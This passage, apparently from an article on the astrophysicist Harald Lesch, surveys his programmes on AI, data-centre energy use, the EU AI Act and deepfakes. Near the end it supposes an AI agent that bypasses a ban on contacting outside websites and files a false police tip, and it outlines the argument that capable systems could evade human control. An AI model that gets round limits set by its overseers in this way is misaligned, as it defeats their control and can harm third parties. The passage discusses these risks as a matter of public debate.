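Although the energy transition is one of Lesch's main subjects, he doesn't appear to have given a figure in a book or an interview for the electricity used by AI, data centres or streaming. He may well have done so in one of his many broadcasts. It is also unclear whether he has ever quantified the water and raw materials they use.

Lesch's argument about planetary limits needs figures on energy use. *Heißhunger nach Energie*, an article from the German green-power supplier EWS Schönau, reports an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about half of it in the United States and a quarter in China. In April 2025 the agency forecast that this would grow by about 15% a year to 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, almost twice Germany's total electricity use in 2024. These totals cover all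 data centres, including those that store photos and run online shops, so they overstate what AI alone consumes.

Figures for a single question to a chatbot are much less reliable. 1E9's *Künstliche Intelligenz und ihr Stromhunger* disputes a widely quoted estimate of 2.9 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT request and considers 0.3 more likely, about as much as 40 seconds of television. Ten billion such requests a day would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours a year at the lower figure and 10.6 at the higher one. Both totals are small compared with the 415 terawatt-hours, but they assume short requests rather than AI agents that work on a task for hours, and they leave out the electricity for training the models. Estimates for video streaming are no more reliable, and some published figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The number of data centres companies build and the source of their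 power therefore probably matter more than the individual chatbot questions a viewer might feel guilty about.

Digital technology can also save energy. *Stromverbrauch von Rechenzentren steigt* (2025), published by iwd, the news service of the employer-funded German Economic Institute, points out that progress in AI could make the generation and use of electricity more efficient. Lesch should find this the most persuasive argument for faster digitalisation. A power system that runs on wind and sun works better if millions of car chargers and heat pumps can be switched on when it is windy, which requires connecting them to a network. Nobody knows yet whether such savings will outweigh the growth in data centres, but anyone who wants a faster energy transition has good reason not to slow all digitalisation.

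### Rules for AI

The phone ban is the only specific rule on digital technology that can safely be credited to Lesch. His view of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is unclear. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. As Scheiter and colleagues explain, it prohibits some uses, including automatic emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, and allows others on conditions that grow stricter with the danger to people's health, safety or rights. Systems that assess pupils can fall into the high-risk group, but the Act doesn't forbid AI in schools in general.

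A law of this kind would fit some of his worries well. His question to Munich Re about Monday and Thursday versions points to a real problem for regulators, who may approve a system that its maker then changes. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Lesch could argue that this rule is too weak or that it is just what he had in mind, but either way he would have to discuss it.

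Lesch plainly supports democratic control in general terms. He and Schwartz quote the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who wrote that democracy rests on the conviction that people can be told the truth. This view suits a man who explains science on television, and his programmes also tend to offer explanation as the remedy. In the August 2026 edition on deepfakes that Oferath covered, the expert's advice concerned viewers' own errors of thinking. Explanation helps people vote sensibly and distrust suspicious videos, but it doesn't let a patient or a bank customer find out what changed in a system over a few days. That requires someone with the legal power to demand the records.

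## What his programmes say about the dangers of AI

Lesch has presented programmes on AI since at least 2021. Most deal with existing harms, such as faked videos, or with changes viewers can expect in their own jobs. He usually explains the terms and asks the questions, and a guest answers them. The programmes are therefore better evidence of what he and his editors think the public should worry about than of what he expects AI to do.

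### Deepfakes in 2021

An early example is a video about deepfakes on his YouTube channel "Terra X Lesch & Co". In *Deepfake*, a 2021 article for the online magazine of the insurer ERGO, Schenk quotes Lesch's explanation that the technique can make people appear to "say or do things that they have never said or done". This definition is uncontroversial, so it reveals little about Lesch's opinions. Schenk adds that anyone could already download deepfake programs for free, and asks what the technique teaches us about our own perception.

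*Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (Madeira and Albrecht, 2025), a study for the German parliament, describes the technology behind deepfakes. In the older kind of face swap, one neural network, the encoder, turns a facial expression into a set of numbers, and another, the decoder, builds a face from such numbers. Developers typically train one encoder on pictures of two people, say Anna and Ben, and a separate decoder for each. The program then encodes each frame of a video of Ben and passes the numbers to Anna's decoder, which draws Anna with Ben's expression.

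The results are most realistic when the program has many pictures of the victim from different angles, which is why many well-known deepfakes show leading politicians. Newer generators are mostly diffusion models. Developers add noise to pictures until they are unrecognisable and train the model to reverse the steps. The model can then turn pure noise into a photorealistic scene that matches a written description. According to GMK's *Was tun gegen Deepfakes?* (2026), a volume for media educators, the visible flaws in AI images have mostly vanished. Lesch's definition still holds, but viewers who learned in 2021 to look for strange hands or blurred edges can now rarely spot a fake that way.

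Schenk also describes a race in which other AI programs try to expose the fakes. Forgers have an advantage because, as Madeira and Albrecht point out, they can use a detector to improve their fakes. Many detectors also recognise only certain kinds of deepfake. Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if platforms applied it to every video. It might recognise 95% of fakes and wrongly flag 5% of genuine videos. If ten in every thousand videos were fake, it would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about fifty genuine ones, so roughly five out of six warnings would be wrong.

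### ChatGPT in 2023

Lesch discussed ChatGPT less than seven months after its release, in the 98-minute programme "ChatGPT & Co – wie intelligent ist KI?" ("How intelligent is AI?"), which appeared on 21 June 2023. He and Marco Smolla, a science editor, talked to Hannah Bast, professor of algorithms and data structures at the University of Freiburg. The programme's description, as given in TheTVDB's *ChatGPT & Co* (2023), includes the questions of whether systems such as ChatGPT are the breakthrough for AI and what dangers the technology could pose if it develops further.

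Schenk recommended this programme too, and praised Bast for trying out AI live and for her vivid examples. The conversation covered how language models work, why they succeeded when they did, what they mean for jobs, the economy and society, and how they differ from search engines and from programs that people write by hand. Both differences matter for safety. A conventional search engine points to a page that somebody wrote, which the reader can judge, whereas a language model composes a new text that may be wrong even though it reads well. A programmer can usually find the line that caused an error in a handwritten program, but a language model has no such line. Lesch made a similar point about "boxes" to UBTaktuell seventeen months later. He may have taken it from conversations like this one, although it is common among people who work on AI.

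Bast is more enthusiastic about AI than her host. In Dein SPIEGEL (2024), a news magazine for children, she called the technology "a revolution, comparable to the invention of the internet". The same article mentions other researchers who compare language models to parrots. Lesch sounded closer to those researchers when he said in May 2025 that AI decides purely on statistical grounds, so his hour and a half with Bast doesn't seem to have changed his mind. The two descriptions are still compatible, because a technology can work by a simple mechanism and change the world, as the steam engine did.

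### AI clips and manipulation in 2026

On 28 July 2026 ZDF announced an episode of "Terra X Harald Lesch" about AI clips and deepfakes. According to the press release, deceptively real AI videos are increasingly flooding the internet, and the line between real and unreal is blurring. Madeira and Albrecht, however, found no exact data on how widely people use deepfake technology, and they doubt the reliability of the few existing studies.

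The guest was Katja Muñoz, and Oferath's article of 4 August covered the four errors of thinking she identified. Psychologists have documented many errors of this kind. For instance, people tend to believe a statement more readily after hearing it several times, and they check a claim less carefully if it suits them. Muñoz's diagnosis continues the question about perception from the 2021 video. In both programmes the viewer is part of the problem, which suggests that Lesch or his editors find this the most useful way to present the danger.

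It is a useful way to present political fakes. A background paper from bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, concludes that deepfakes have apparently not decided any democratic election so far, with the possible exception of Slovakia in 2023. Two days before that vote, a faked recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss buying votes. Voters who ask why such a recording has appeared just before an election have some protection against it. According to the paper, the damage is likely to be particularly serious in local politics, because a candidate for mayor has fewer people to spot and correct a fake than a chancellor does.

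Viewers can also become too suspicious. Madeira and Albrecht warn that merely suspecting a fake can damage people's trust in the news. A mayor filmed taking a bribe can call the video a deepfake, and an audience that has just heard how convincing deepfakes are may believe him. Programmes like Lesch's therefore need to teach people when to trust a recording as well as when to doubt it, for example by showing how a newsroom traces a clip to the person who filmed it.

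Many victims, though, are harmed whether or not the audience makes errors of thinking. A woman whose colleagues pass round a pornographic deepfake of her is humiliated even if they all know it is fake. Madeira and Albrecht describe such images as a form of sexual violence that can drive women out of public life. As of August 2025 they saw gaps in German law on sexualised deepfakes of adults, and victims reported that the authorities often showed little willingness to prosecute, so these women need both a law and prosecutors who apply it. The best defence against fraud with a cloned voice is a rule, such as always ringing back on a known number before transferring money. An accountant who follows it doesn't have to decide whether the boss's voice sounded real.

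### Robots, fear and self-improvement

AI plays a smaller part in several other programmes. The October 2023 episode of "Leschs Kosmos" on Germany's ageing population showed a nursing robot and remote ultrasound, and presented machines mainly as help for a country that will be short of carers. Lesch's programmes as a whole therefore give a less gloomy picture of AI than the two on deepfakes.

An episode about fear, broadcast on 10 March 2026, included technological upheaval as one cause among many, alongside war, inflation and climate change. The production company, ndF, says the aim is to counter fear before populists can exploit it. This aim is slightly at odds with the August episode, since a film about fakes that people can hardly recognise is likely to frighten some viewers. Lesch could answer that an explained danger frightens people less than a vague one, which would fit his remark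 to UBTaktuell that people fear AI partly because they don't know what goes on inside it.

"Der Traum vom besseren Menschen" ("The Dream of the Better Human"), whose first part ZDF broadcast on 24 November 2026, includes AI coaching. According to Viply, Lesch visits research laboratories and operating theatres to ask how far people should go to optimise themselves. Of all the programmes, this one is closest in subject to *Unberechenbar*. Someone who lets an app score her sleep, meals and mood every day is voluntarily applying Excelisation to herself. A diabetic who uses AI to monitor his blood sugar is also turning part of his life into numbers, but he has good reason to do so.

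### Superintelligence and present harms

Lesch doesn't appear to have said publicly whether he thinks superintelligence could threaten humanity. The nearest he has come is the joke about God in the May 2025 interview. It closely resembles "Answer", a 1954 short story by the American writer Fredric Brown. In the story, the computer gives the same reply, a man rushes to turn it off, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. Brown was writing about a machine that people can no longer control, but Lesch used the joke to make fun of the idea that AI could settle such questions.

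His choice of subjects suggests a focus on present harms, but this is weak evidence of his own views. Editors propose many of the topics, and a fake video is much easier to show on television than a system that doesn't exist yet. The June 2023 programme also covered the dangers of further development, so he hasn't refused to discuss the future. He may well consider superintelligence unlikely, or he may think an astrophysicist has little to add.

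On 20 October 2026, the AI researcher Hans Uszkoreit, an ethicist and a digital expert debated AI risk on ZDF's talk show "Markus Lanz". Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* ("Is AI already superintelligent?") reports that Lanz had to interrupt when an expert talked about doom scenarios. *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat* (Ewald, 2026) recounts that the digital expert rejected Bill Gates's warnings about AI and explained why the big AI companies are now calling for state involvement. It is reasonable to suspect the companies' motives, since they may, for example, want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. However, a warning can be true even if it benefits the company that gives it.

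ARD, Germany's other national public broadcaster, went further in November with a documentary in which some of the world's leading computer scientists discuss whether AI will be humanity's last invention and could even end civilisation. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nobelpreisträger über KI* called it perhaps the most important television documentary of the year. The article's headline quotes a comparison from the programme that if human history were a day, we would probably be in its last second. This image gives viewers no way to judge how likely a catastrophe is.

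Such warnings rest roughly on the argument that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has more resources. A system far more capable than people could therefore do better at its goal by evading their control, and it might succeed, even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. The argument doesn't require the system to have hopes or experiences, so Lesch's point that AI lacks an inner perspective doesn't answer it. A better objection would be that present systems don't pursue lasting goals. Von der Malsburg says this about language models and considers it a defect. The objection is less reassuring when people give a model a task, a web browser and several hours to work on it.

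German experts have argued for years about whether such talk distracts from existing problems. Science Media Center (2023), which arranges briefings for journalists, took up the question on 1 December 2023. Its moderator recalled the earlier complaint that "diffuse" future themes distract from biased systems, the precarious conditions of people who label training data, and the market power of a few firms. The moderator said those problems remained unsolved, and that the companies' power and lack of accountability had partly grown worse. Even so, the organisers thought the debate had matured enough to discuss superintelligence without being accused of creating a distraction.

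AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own, make the division harder to maintain. Suppose a company tests an agent that can browse the web and forbids it to send anything to outside websites. The agent gets stuck, bypasses the restriction and submits a false tip to a police website, where the tip ends up as spam.

Such a case would be far from extinction, but it would be a present harm of the same kind that worries people who warn about superintelligence, because a system would have got round a limit that people had set. The result is a nuisance when the system is weak and the spam filter is effective, but it could be far worse with a much more capable system. People can want the problem solved before then without being sure that superintelligence is coming.

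The company that runs the agent would have to restrict its internet access. Explaining errors of thinking to viewers would not help here, because no viewer would have made one. Lesch's remarks about boxes that nobody can see into, and about software that changes between Monday and Thursday, are more relevant than anything in the August episode. An episode built around those remarks, with a guest who tests AI agents for a living, would suit him.

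### Influence and criticism

It is hard to tell how many people these programmes have influenced. ZDF's subscriber figure for "Terra X Lesch & Co" dates from 2018, before any of the AI programmes discussed here, and there seem to be no published viewing figures for the individual programmes. Some of their reach came through other outlets, such as ERGO's magazine, which recommended the deepfake video and the conversation with Bast. ERGO belongs to Munich Re, whose representative Lesch questioned about insuring AI. Teachers may well show his videos in class, since they are free and short enough for a lesson, but nobody seems to have documented how often they show the ones on AI.

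Named critics of his views on AI are equally hard to find. Lesch has had public opponents for years over climate and energy, but those disputes have no bearing on whether he is right about AI. Thinkers such as Gabriel reject a position on AI very like his, but they don't argue with him. The most likely reason is that he has said so little that a specialist would need to answer. His reply in one press interview lasted 37 seconds, and the disputable claims in the programmes come mostly from guests.

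Lesch arguably gives too little time to AI systems themselves and to the companies that build them. He might reply that a half-hour programme late in the evening should concentrate on what viewers can do for themselves. That would justify the focus of the August episode, but it is a poor reason to leave the systems and companies out for years.

Two recent disputes about AI images concern Lesch's broadcaster, not him. In October 2026, *Wenn die historische Wahrheit egal ist* ("When historical truth doesn't matter"; Warkus, 2026) criticised history programmes that use AI to invent scenes, including a short "Terra X History" film that shows men in three-cornered hats plotting in a Boston tavern in 1773. Warkus argues that we learn more from such pictures about popular culture than about the events. One reader replied that AI makes no difference, because producers used to film the same sort of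 scene with underpaid amateur actors. This is partly right, but viewers recognise a costumed actor as an actor, while a convincing AI clip of a recent enough subject can be mistaken for archive film.

The other, more serious dispute concerns an AI-generated video of crying mothers and children. ZDF's evening news programme, the "heute journal", showed it without a label in a February 2026 report on the US immigration police. In *The AI images in the "heute journal" are a serious breach*, a commentary for the technology site heise, Briegleb recounts how ZDF first blamed a technical error. It later admitted that its own rules ban AI-generated images of people and events in the news, and its head of news apologised on air. Briegleb suspects that the editors altered the report on purpose, because ZDF had broadcast a version with only genuine pictures two days earlier, but he doesn't prove it.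 Viewers who believed the pictures had made no error of thinking, since they had followed most advice on spotting fakes and trusted a public broadcaster's news.
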